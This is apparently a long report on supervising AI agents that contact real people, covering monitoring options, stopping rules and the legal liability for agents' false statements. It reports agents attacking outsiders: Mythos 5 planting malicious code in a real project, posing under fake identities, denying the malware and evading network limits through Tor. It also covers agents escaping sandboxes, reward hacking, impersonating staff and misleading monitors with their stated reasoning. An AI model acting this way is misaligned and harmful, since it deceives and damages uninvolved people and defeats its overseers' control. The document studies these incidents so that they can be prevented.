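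Most of the serious actions came from one attempt by Mythos 5. While searching the web for words related to its task, the agent found a real open-source project and mistook it for part of the exercise. It submitted a bug fix that contained malicious code, wrote to the project's maintainers under invented names, and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. When another GitHub user warned publicly that the fix was malware, the agent denied it and used the reviewer account to support the denial. A maintainer rejected the code. Willison (2026) reproduces the institute's 34.5-hour timeline of this attempt.

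iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning about whether any of this was real: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely ..." The agent still appears to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected traffic going through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and about an hour after the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. So nearly all of the delay came before the alert. The alert was partly luck, since the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub and might have found another way.

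The GitHub user seems to have recognised the malware before anyone at AISI knew about it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The supervision that stopped the worst outcome came from strangers who had never agreed to provide it.

The institute blames the open internet access, the lack of any instruction to leave outsiders alone, and the agent's persistence. It adds that nobody had built a way to monitor the test as it ran, and that in some runs a misconfigured prompt misled the agent into believing it could solve the task only by going outside its limits. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

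The open internet access is the hardest to excuse. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had the means to restrict access. Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" after reading that the agents had an open connection and no filters. He had the benefit of hindsight, but an experimenter doesn't need to predict an attack on a volunteer to ask why one test lacks a safeguard that all the others have.

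AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI reported that it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and that it could resume most of the work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI also arranged for METR to review the incident independently. That review was still pending when AISI's own researchers published a longer investigation in the autumn.

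### Whether a clear instruction would have been enough

The easiest precaution is a sentence in the prompt telling the agent what it may not do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much such a sentence would have helped. They took the record of the worst attempt at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, condensed it into the kind of summary that agents use when their records grow too long, and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 steps, while a simulator without internet access generated the responses to its actions.

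With about four additions, the model more often than not said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task without being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling the model in capital letters not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

They present this as a failure, and it is worrying that an agent ever ignores so plain an order, but the order cut attacks from every sample to about one in eight. With only 25 samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 31%. The agent was also already about to attack, and an instruction at the start of the task might have worked better. AISI should therefore have included one, though it would not have made monitoring unnecessary.

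The same experiment is evidence against two simple kinds of supervision. One is to ask the agent periodically whether its plans are acceptable. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The other is to search the agent's reasoning for signs that it knows it may hurt someone. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

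A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated. Its evidence was weak, such as a project file meant for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the model's earlier break-ins because the model justified them in its reasoning. A monitor should therefore compare an agent's actions with a list of what it may do, and give little weight to the agent's reasons.

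### Five kinds of supervision, from cheap to expensive

Suppose Ines's agent is going to send 300 emails and Tom needs a minute to check each one.

Limiting the agent's access is the least work. It would take perhaps half an hour to set up the agent's account so that it can write only to twenty hall managers who have agreed to participate, and Tom wouldn't have to read anything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access. On 16 October, three American agencies published voluntary practices for testing AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend a strict list of permitted connections, with a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs.

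Limits fail when somebody sets them up wrongly, as the break-ins through Irregular's test environment showed. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that professional security testers already write excluded targets and stop conditions into their contracts. These don't help if both sides are mistaken about the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the latter may be false, and a model that discovers this may start to doubt that anything else it sees is real.

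Reviewing the logs afterwards also takes fairly little effort, because software can do most of it and nobody has to wait. It can't stop the harm, but it can prevent a repetition if the reviewers find the harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that missed a set with internet access. As a result, the company didn't learn of a January break-in until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. iTnews reports that AISI has reviewed about 40,000 of its own transcripts.

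Sampling means that Tom reads a random tenth of the emails, which takes half an hour. If he reads a fraction r of them, the chance that exactly k falsehoods get past him before he catches one is (1 − r)^k × r. The average number that get past him is:

(1 − r)/r

If Tom reads a tenth of the emails (r = 0.1), nine falsehoods get through on average before he catches the first. If he reads half, the average is one. Bad luck can make the number much higher, and at r = 0.1 there is about a 10% chance that 22 or more will get through. These figures assume that Tom recognises every falsehood he reads. If he recognises only half of them, his chance of catching any given falsehood at r = 0.1 falls to one in twenty, and the average rises to 19.

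Sampling is therefore useful for estimating how often an agent makes things up, but it does little to protect the people the agent writes to. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but says it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward.

In live review, software reads everything as it happens and alerts a person. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed the record of July's attack on Hugging Face through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI built the system after the attack, so its success in the replay is unsurprising. A better test came in September, when a model in training reached the internet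 through a misconfigured network setting. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person was looking at the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

Such a system would probably have worked fast enough for AISI. If it had flagged the first false identity within 30 minutes and the institute had then needed an hour to shut everything down, as it did on 28 July, the agent would have had that identity for up to an hour and a half. But a 15-minute delay is far too long to stop an email, which arrives in seconds. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, then ends the task and alerts a person. An experimenter whose agent writes to strangers needs a monitor that can block messages before they go out.

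Having Tom approve all 300 emails takes the most time, five hours, but it is the only option that gives a person the chance to stop the first falsehood. Reading an email is worthwhile if p × d × h is greater than c, where p is the chance that the email contains a falsehood, d the chance that Tom notices it, h the loss it would cause the recipient and c the cost of the minute Tom takes to read the email. Suppose that minute costs 50p and he notices 80% of falsehoods. If an ordinary enquiry has a 1% chance of containing a falsehood that would cost the recipient £20, reading it prevents only 16p of harm on average (0.01 × 0.8 × £20), so it isn't worthwhile. Reading an email that promises to pay £300 is worthwhile, because at the same 1% chance it prevents £2.40 of harm on average.

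Tom can review each message that promises money, names a supporter or claims an identity before approving it, and sample the rest. Ines then doesn't need to choose between reading everything and reading a random tenth. Whoever now approves the AI Village's outreach emails could check such claims in the same minute.

### Matching supervision to the experiment

An experimenter who lets an agent book a hall shouldn't have to take the same precautions as one who lets it attack a network. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose the Deception Research Levels, a scale for research on AI deception modelled on biosafety levels. Biosafety levels set a laboratory's precautions for handling a germ according to what the germ can do, regardless of the scientist's intentions.

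The scale rates a project on five dimensions: how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, and how many of five ethical principles a misuse would violate. The worst rating determines the project's level, so that four low ratings can't offset a high one. Each level keeps the safeguards of the levels below it and adds more.

| Level | Research it covers | Added safeguards |
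|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief deception that the researchers reveal at once | Standard research practice and documentation |
| 2 | Longer deception in a bounded setting, or of people who have consented | Separate storage, access controls, publication guidelines |
| 3 | Deception that could cause significant or lasting harm | Institutional oversight, built-in monitoring, and work on detecting the deception |
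| 4 | Deception designed or optimised to escape detection or cause irreversible harm | Notice to a regulator, outside security audits, limits on publication |

AISI's test would probably belong on level 3, since malicious code in a public project can do lasting damage. Level 3 requires built-in monitoring, which the institute lacked. But an institute testing hacking skills may not think of its work as deception research, and someone using an agent to run a shop certainly won't. Starace and colleagues warn that a scheme covering only systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive would miss those that learn to deceive while pursuing something else, yet most of the research they classify involves deliberate deception.

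Emails to unsuspecting charities are also hard to place on the scale. The harm is small and a correction can undo much of it, which suggests a low level, but level 2 is for settings that are bounded or where people have consented, and the charities hadn't consented. The scale would suit field experiments better if contacting people without their consent automatically raised the level, and if experimenters rated what their agent could do with its tools, whether or not anyone wanted it to deceive.

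### Stopping rules in medicine and for agents

Supervisors also have to decide when to stop, and they decide badly in the middle of an experiment they care about. To address this problem in medicine, many large clinical trials have an independent committee, often called a data and safety monitoring board, that reviews the results at intervals during the trial. The doctors who run the trial usually don't see these results. The board recommends stopping if one treatment is clearly doing harm, or is so much better that it would be wrong to withhold it.

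The researchers set the stopping boundaries before the trial starts, partly because checking the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. A treatment that does nothing has a 5% chance of passing the usual statistical test if the data are checked once, and about a 14% chance of passing at least once if they are checked five times at equal intervals. Trials therefore often require much stronger evidence at the early checks than at the end. Some events, such as a death that the drug probably caused, can halt a trial regardless of the statistical results.

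A stopping rule for an agent that writes to strangers could likewise have two parts:

- Stop at once if the agent uses a false identity to get something from someone, or takes money by means of a falsehood.
- Pause if a batch of 100 messages contains four false statements.

During a pause, the agent sends nothing until somebody outside the project has read the record of what happened. The American agencies' practices include shutdown policies for unintended activity and for monitoring failures. Monitoring failures are worth adding to the rule, because an experimenter whose monitor has crashed can't know how many falsehoods she has missed.

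To see how often the pause would trigger, suppose that the messages are independent, that each contains at most one falsehood, and that Tom checks every one. The chance of exactly k falsehoods in 100 messages is C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k), where p is the true rate of falsehoods per message and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of 100. If the true rate is 1%, the chances of zero, one, two and three falsehoods are 36.6%, 37.0%, 18.5% and 6.1%, which add up to 98.2% and leave a 1.8% chance of a pause. If the true rate is 10%, the same four chances add up to 0.8%, which leaves a 99.2% chance of a pause.

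| True rate of false messages | Chance of a pause within 100 messages | Average number of messages until the fourth falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 400 |
| 2% | 14% | 200 |
| 4% | 57% | 100 |
| 10% | 99.2% | 40 |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 8 |

The rule separates good agents from bad ones well, but it pauses an agent with a 4% rate of falsehoods only about half the time. An experimenter who considers 4% unacceptable should pause at two or three falsehoods and accept more false alarms. False alarms also accumulate across batches, as they do in a trial with many interim analyses. Over ten batches, an agent with a 1% rate has about a 17% chance of being paused at least once.

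This rule works poorly if Tom reads only a sample of the messages. If the agent gets 10% of its messages wrong and Tom reads a tenth of them, he finds one falsehood per 100 messages sent on average, the same as if he read every message from an agent with a 1% error rate. The chance of a pause then drops from 99.2% to 1.8%. Ines could count falsehoods per 100 messages read rather than per 100 sent, but Tom would then find the fourth falsehood only after the agent had sent about 400 messages, and he would have missed about 36 others by then.

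Stopping rules are most useful when harm is hardest to predict. Hardly anyone would predict that a false claim will get into an agent's notes and be repeated in all 300 of its emails, but a checker who recognises the claim as false can stop the agent after four. Most of the Village's emails contained errors, so a rule of stopping after four false emails would have paused its agents within about eight messages if somebody had been checking facts. In AISI's case, the first fake identity would have been enough reason to stop.

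### How experimenters have decided to stop

Andon Labs has said it is ready to step in if its agents do something illegal or unethical. That is better than having no rule, but someone must still decide, while the café is serving customers, whether impersonating an employee in an email to a regulator is serious enough to intervene. A written list of acts that require stopping the agent would settle this beforehand.

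OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026 after their agents reached real systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused certain workloads that could run code or use the internet. On 7 August it also paused internal work on its next model, Astra, until it met stricter security controls. Eleven days later, its largest planned training run of one type was still on hold. In November, OpenAI said it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development.

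Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own evaluations. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August, awaiting human review. These pauses must have been expensive, and both Anthropic and OpenAI named changes they wanted to make before restarting. OpenAI also had a threshold set in advance. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's tests had found that Astra might meet the critical level for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023 to track dangerous capabilities. That threshold concerns what a model can do, but a stopping rule also has to cover what an agent has already done to outsiders. The pauses came after agents had broken into outsiders' systems, so they protected only people who might have been affected later.

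Anthropic had stopped much earlier on another occasion. In February it noticed that a model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks, and it discarded three days of training to remove this behavior. No outsider had been harmed, and the loss was small because the company acted on an early sign. But automated warnings are a weak stopping rule if reviewers can easily dismiss them. Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer.

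All these decisions also lacked the independence of a monitoring board. At OpenAI, a safety group overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies have promised to let outside experts work inside them. The arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic's first such evaluator, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A board for a small experiment would be easier to set up. Ines could ask two colleagues from another department to read her agent's messages twice a week, and agree beforehand that either of them can stop it.

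Supervision doesn't help if the person in charge sees the problem and lets the agent continue, as MJ Rathbun's operator did for six days after the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

### Whether stepping in spoils the observation

Experimenters run open-ended agents to find out what they do by themselves, and every intervention changes how the agents behave. An agent that knows a person reads its emails may write better ones. If Tom stops it after four falsehoods, nobody learns what later ones it would have told. Tekofsky could show how the agents turned a polite refusal into a claim of worldwide adoption only because they had kept writing, and a pause after eight emails would have interrupted that process.

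Stopping a run early does lose some of what the experimenters set out to learn, but often not much. AISI wanted to measure how well its agents could break into a practice network. Once an agent was emailing strangers under invented names, the rest of the run had little to do with that question, so AISI would have lost almost nothing it had set out to learn by stopping it.

An experimenter can also block the messages without stopping the agent. She can hold back the false email, have another model write the charity's reply, and let the agent continue. Järviniemi and colleagues studied the attack on the maintainer in roughly this way, and with reruns they could learn more about its causes than they could have from one uninterrupted run.

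But agents may notice that the replies are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it was too often aware that it was in a simulation. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than its predecessors partly because it thought it might be in an alignment test. So as models improve, simulated replies will become less reliable evidence of how agents treat real people. Charities that have agreed to receive an agent's messages may then be the better substitute. Both simulated replies and consenting charities are better than letting agents send false emails to people who haven't agreed.

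### The data that would fix the thresholds

The figures of four falsehoods in 100 messages and a £20 loss are both guesses. To set a threshold properly, an experimenter needs to know how often agents like hers make false statements to outsiders on similar tasks, and how much the recipients lose as a result. Sage and Andon Labs could publish these rates from their logs, but someone would have to ask the recipients about their losses. It would also help to know how much time usually passes between the first warning sign and the first harm. OpenAI's replay suggests more than 30 hours for one attack, whereas the first false email to a charity allows no time.

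The last figure is how many falsehoods the checker notices. Ines could measure this in an afternoon by slipping twenty false emails of her own into Tom's queue and counting how many he stops.

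## Fraud and misrepresentation when no person knew the statement was false

Some false emails will get past Tom however carefully he checks, and one of them may cost somebody money. Most people would call that fraud, but it may not legally be fraud, which requires a person who knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. There may be no such person behind an unplanned falsehood. Other rules depend less on anyone's state of mind, though each covers only some of the things agents have told strangers.

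### A $500 payment for a false endorsement

Suppose Ines now works at a private, non-profit university in the United States and tells an agent to find sponsors for a first-aid course. The agent emails Mr Reyes, a gym owner, and says that a national heart charity has endorsed the course. The charity has never heard of the course. Mr Reyes pays $500 to have his gym's name on the leaflets. The charity publicly denies the endorsement, nobody signs up, and Mr Reyes gets nothing for his money.

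American states word the elements of fraud differently, but these five are standard:

| Element | What Mr Reyes has to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The email said something untrue | Easy, because the charity never endorsed the course |
| Scienter | Ines knew it was untrue, or was reckless about whether it was true | Fails, because she didn't know about the claim |
| Intent to induce reliance | She meant him to act on it | Arguable, because she wanted sponsors but never chose this way of winning them |
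| Reliance | He paid because of it, and had good enough reason to believe it | Likely, unless something in the email should have made him suspicious |
| Loss | It left him worse off | Yes, by $500 |

In the table, the agent's words count as Ines's own, but whether they do is a separate question. Even if they do, his claim fails for lack of scienter. She may have been careless to let the agent write unchecked, but under settled law, carelessness alone isn't fraud.

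Mr Reyes might argue that the agent itself knew. Andon Labs' vending agent, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that it had no names for its pricing team and then supplied four. But an agent isn't a legal person, so a court would have to attribute the software's "knowledge" to whoever ran it. A lawyer could argue for this by analogy with employers, who can be liable for an employee's fraud, but the analogy is weak because the employee is a person with a guilty mind.

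A fraud claim can have problems besides scienter. In AISI's test, an agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer rejected the code, so he neither relied on the lies nor lost money through them, even though the fake identities would look like fraud to most people.

### When the experimenter knows and carries on

The classic test for scienter comes from the English case *Derry v Peek* (1889). Sir Henry Peek bought shares in a company whose prospectus claimed the right to run trams by steam power. The company needed a government department's consent, which the directors had taken for granted and the department largely refused. Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or is "careless whether it be true or false". The directors won because they had honestly believed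 what they wrote. The House of Lords explained that lacking reasonable grounds for a belief may be evidence of fraud, but doesn't necessarily amount to it. LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek*, updated in March 2026, says the case is still good law in England, and American courts apply a broadly similar test.

Now suppose that Ines opens the agent's sent folder on Monday and finds the invented endorsement in 12 of the last 20 emails. She lets the agent continue because she is curious how the claim will develop. On Thursday it writes to Mr Reyes. Ines hasn't read that email, but she can no longer honestly believe that the agent's claims about endorsements are true, so she can't rely on honest belief as the directors did.

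This is an argument by analogy, because the directors approved their own prospectus, whereas Ines never saw the email to Mr Reyes. Her lawyer would say she had no belief about it. That defence is weak once she knows what the agent has been writing, because having no view and letting the email go out anyway is close to being "careless whether it be true or false". Her scientific purpose wouldn't help her, because Lord Herschell added that the motive for a fraud doesn't matter.

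The argument shouldn't extend to Sunday, when Ines knew only that language models sometimes make things up. On Monday she learned which false claim her own agent was making and to whom. *Derry* separates fraud from carelessness, so the words "doesn't believe it" can't be read literally. They would then cover every email that an experimenter hadn't read, and even a careful experimenter would commit fraud on the first day.

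Even if no one knew the agent's statement was false when it wrote to Mr Reyes on Sunday, Ines could also face a fraud claim if she learns the truth before he pays on Wednesday and doesn't tell him. Section 551 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier edition of the American summary of the law, requires a party to a business deal to correct an earlier statement if she learns before the deal is complete that it is false. If she keeps quiet, the law can treat her silence as a knowingly false statement. The rule is well established, and only its application to an agent's email is new. Ines could avoid the problem by sending a correction to all 12 recipients on Monday afternoon.

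### Careless statements that cost money

*Derry* left people with no claim for fraud when an honest but careless statement cost them money. LawTeacher notes that Parliament soon responded with the Directors Liability Act 1890, which dealt with prospectuses. The House of Lords provided a more general remedy in 1963, in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*. An advertising agency had asked, through its own bank, whether a customer of another bank could pay its bills. That bank replied "without responsibility" that the customer was good for its ordinary business. The customer failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The Lords held that a person who takes on responsibility for a statement can be liable for making it carelessly, even without a contract. The customer's bank was not liable because it had disclaimed responsibility.

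The American version is negligent misrepresentation, in Section 552 of the same Restatement, which doesn't require anyone to have known that the statement was false. It covers people who, in their work or in a deal in which they have a financial interest, carelessly supply false information to guide others in business. They must pay for the financial losses of those who justifiably rely on the information. Many states follow this section.

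Mr Reyes has a reasonable claim under this rule, even for an email that the agent sent on Sunday. Ines was doing her job, the sponsorship was a business transaction for his gym, and she had no one checking statements about supporters. But he would have no claim if he had given the $500 as a private donation, because the information wouldn't have guided him in business. A charity worker who wastes an afternoon on a false email will also struggle to claim, because the rule is meant for financial loss.

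Justified reliance is the least predictable of the three limits. A cautious gym owner would ring the charity before paying, and a court might expect this of someone who gets an email from a stranger. A notice in the email that an AI wrote it gives him more reason to check. But a named charity's endorsement is the sort of fact people use to decide whether to trust a stranger, and $500 is a small enough sum that some people wouldn't investigate.

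An experimenter might copy the bank's disclaimer by adding "this agent may make mistakes" to every email. She could cite *Hedley Byrne* in support, but the bank was answering a question as a favour, while her agent is asking for money. A general warning at the bottom of an email also does little to correct a specific claim made earlier in it.

### Deceptive practices without intent

Consumer law often doesn't require scienter. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under settled law, the Commission (FTC) can prove deception without showing that anybody meant to deceive consumers or that a particular customer lost money. It only has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions.

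A shop run by an agent is an easy case. If Luna told Andon Market's customers to pay into an invented account, as Claudius once told Anthropic's staff, Andon Labs couldn't defend itself to the FTC by saying that no human had planned it.

The FTC Act generally does not cover genuine non-profits, such as Ines's university, because it applies to companies that do business for their own profit or that of their members. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court allowed the FTC to act against a non-profit association because it brought substantial economic benefits to its members, who were dentists in business for profit. Someone could argue by analogy that a non-profit which tests agents is working for the benefit of AI companies. That argument seems weak unless the companies are members of the non-profit or control it, since research on a product often helps its maker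 without being done on the maker's behalf.

Mr Reyes also cannot sue under Section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it. Many states have consumer laws that individuals can use, but these differ in whether they cover non-profits and small businesses. So the same false endorsement could break a rule that needs no intent if a company's agent sends it, but no such rule if a university's agent does. This difference makes sense as a limit on one agency's powers, but not from the point of view of the person who paid.

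### Agents that pass for people

California's bot law would have done little for most of the people whom agents have misled about being human. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also aim to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Users are not liable if they clearly and conspicuously disclose that the bot is a bot. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives the law's definition of a bot as an automated account whose actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person".

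An experimenter whose agent unexpectedly claims to be human has neither intention. Continuing after she finds out doesn't clearly change this, because the law requires intent, whereas recklessness can be enough for fraud. But if she leaves the claim in place because it brings in sales, a court could infer that she now intends it.

The law applies only to sales and votes. Luna interviewed people for jobs by phone, not online, and was not obviously trying to sell them something. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee on 29 August 2025.

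By contrast, a provider can breach Article 50 of the EU AI Act without anyone intending to mislead. The article requires providers to design an agent so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the article has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to comply, but only with a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on the systems' output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

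An agent also has to disclose whom it is acting for, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). If the provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will write to people, the agent should identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be writing to a person, including one who works for an organisation. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough. These details are the Commission's non-binding reading of the Act, and the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed the guidelines' formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

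Mona, the AI agent at the café in Stockholm, reportedly impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators in the spring, before Article 50 applied. If Mona did this now, the official reading the email would be entitled to learn that an AI had written it. The exemption for free and open-source software doesn't remove the duties in Article 50, but someone who publishes only a component, such as a memory tool, has no duty under the article.

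Pure research may still be exempt from Article 50. The Commission gives the example of a team that builds a talking system to find out whether people can distinguish it from a human. The team doesn't have to tell them that they are talking to an AI, though ordinary research ethics and data protection rules still apply. An academic experiment whose agent emails charities only to see what happens might also be exempt, so Article 50 could fail to protect people who don't know they are in an experiment.

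### False statements about a named person

Defamation law protects people from false statements that damage their reputation. In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. It described an imaginary one instead, in which the founder of a gun-rights group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

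Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, lists three independent grounds for the decision: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters couldn't show fault, and he had no damages to recover. On the first ground, Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025) cites ChatGPT's warnings about inaccuracy and Riehl's admission that he hadn't believed the story.

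In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) argued that OpenAI must know it is spreading falsehoods, because it constantly tells users that its product makes things up. He compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true and tells it anyway. The court disagreed, saying that a publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake" (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog). Otherwise, anyone who ran a language model would be liable for every error, however much care they took.

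That reasoning helps an experimenter whose only warning was general knowledge about language models, as Ines's was on Sunday. It helps her less once she has seen a particular false claim and left the agent running. OpenAI also had evidence of its precautions. The ABA Journal reports that the judge cited an expert's opinion that the company led the industry in trying to reduce errors. An experimenter with no checks couldn't offer similar evidence.

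The first ground is harder to apply to agents, because strangers who read an agent's email or blog post haven't agreed to any terms and probably haven't seen any warnings. Some readers evidently believed MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. American law largely protects guesses about a person's motives as opinion, but not the invented details that the agent presented as fact. If a court treated Shambaugh as a private person, he would only have to show that the operator was negligent. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An operator who hadn't read the post couldn't easily have had actual malice when it appeared. Leaving it online after learning that parts of it were false would look worse.

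Loss may be easier to show in other cases. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes Wolf River Electric's March 2025 suit. The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google's AI output that the company had settled a case with the state's attorney general. Wolf River says the state had never sued it.

A regional court in Munich has since rejected a defence much like OpenAI's. On 28 May 2026 it held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google had argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the judges replied that the summary was a statement in its own right and gave readers no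 hint that it was unreliable. They ordered Google to stop making the claims.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Walters wanted damages, which required him to prove fault, whereas German courts can order someone to stop without finding fault. The Munich ruling also isn't final, because Google said it would appeal. But the facts of the Munich case resemble what happens when an experimenter ignores a complaint. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search on 10 February 2026 produced much the same claims about a "fraud scheme" even after the companies concerned had sent Google a formal warning.

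### Ayres and Balkin's objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that the law stop requiring proof of scienter in cases involving AI. They argue that AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do, so a rule that depends on intention might let people who use them escape liability. They suggest two remedies that the law already uses elsewhere. The law can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can ignore intentions and make liability depend on whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

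Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation and copyright. If the law changed as they propose, Mr Reyes would no longer have to prove that Ines knew of the false endorsement, only that she hadn't taken reasonable care in choosing, instructing or checking the agent. They also cite a US Senate bill of December 2023 that would have removed the scienter requirement from securities cases involving AI, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

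Their main argument is that the law's reasons for considering a speaker's state of mind don't apply to programs. American law protects people who make false statements about politicians without knowing they are false, because many would say nothing if an honest mistake could ruin them. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't fall silent for fear of a lawsuit. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Without such a rule, an employer might be liable for a dishonest salesman's lies but would not be liable for using a program that made the same false statements.

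In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) call the view that AI can't have intentions "metaphysical denial". They point out that the law has never needed to look inside anyone's mind to find intent. Courts enforce contracts according to what the parties' words and actions conveyed, and they convict companies, which have no minds. A court could therefore treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people behind the agent.

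This is a good objection to the claim that intention has no place in these cases. An agent that fails to pass on the doubts in a charity's letter is different from one that notes it has no names and then invents four, but a test of reasonable care could treat both as failures of supervision. Gervais and Nay overstate the disagreement, though. Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to programs where the law requires them, and all four want people, not programs, to be liable.

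They would differ most over punishment. American courts can award punitive damages for fraud, on top of compensation for the victim's loss. If the agent's apparent intention were enough to establish fraud, Ines could face punitive damages for Sunday's email, which she neither wanted nor knew about. It seems fairer to make her pay Mr Reyes for his loss if she didn't take reasonable care, and to limit fraud penalties to what she did after Monday.

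Ayres and Balkin's argument about silence also needs a qualification, because the person running a program may fear lawsuits even though the program doesn't. She can meet their standard by taking care, which removes most of this worry. But neither approach helps Mr Reyes if he can't find her. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that agents now act "sometimes with no identifiable human" bearing responsibility.

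## When an agent's promises and statements count as the experimenter's own

Mr Reyes, the gym owner who paid $500 because of an invented endorsement, has a claim only if the agent's email counts as a statement by Ines or her university. If a human assistant had written the email, a court would apply old and fairly clear rules about when people are liable for what others do on their behalf. Those rules don't fit software, but courts and legislatures have other ways to attribute an agent's words to whoever runs it.

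### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, as an estate agent acts for a homeowner. The legal scholar Noam Kolt quotes the standard American definition in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), under which one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other "manifests assent or otherwise consents so to act". A language model isn't a person, and nothing it writes counts as consent in this sense.

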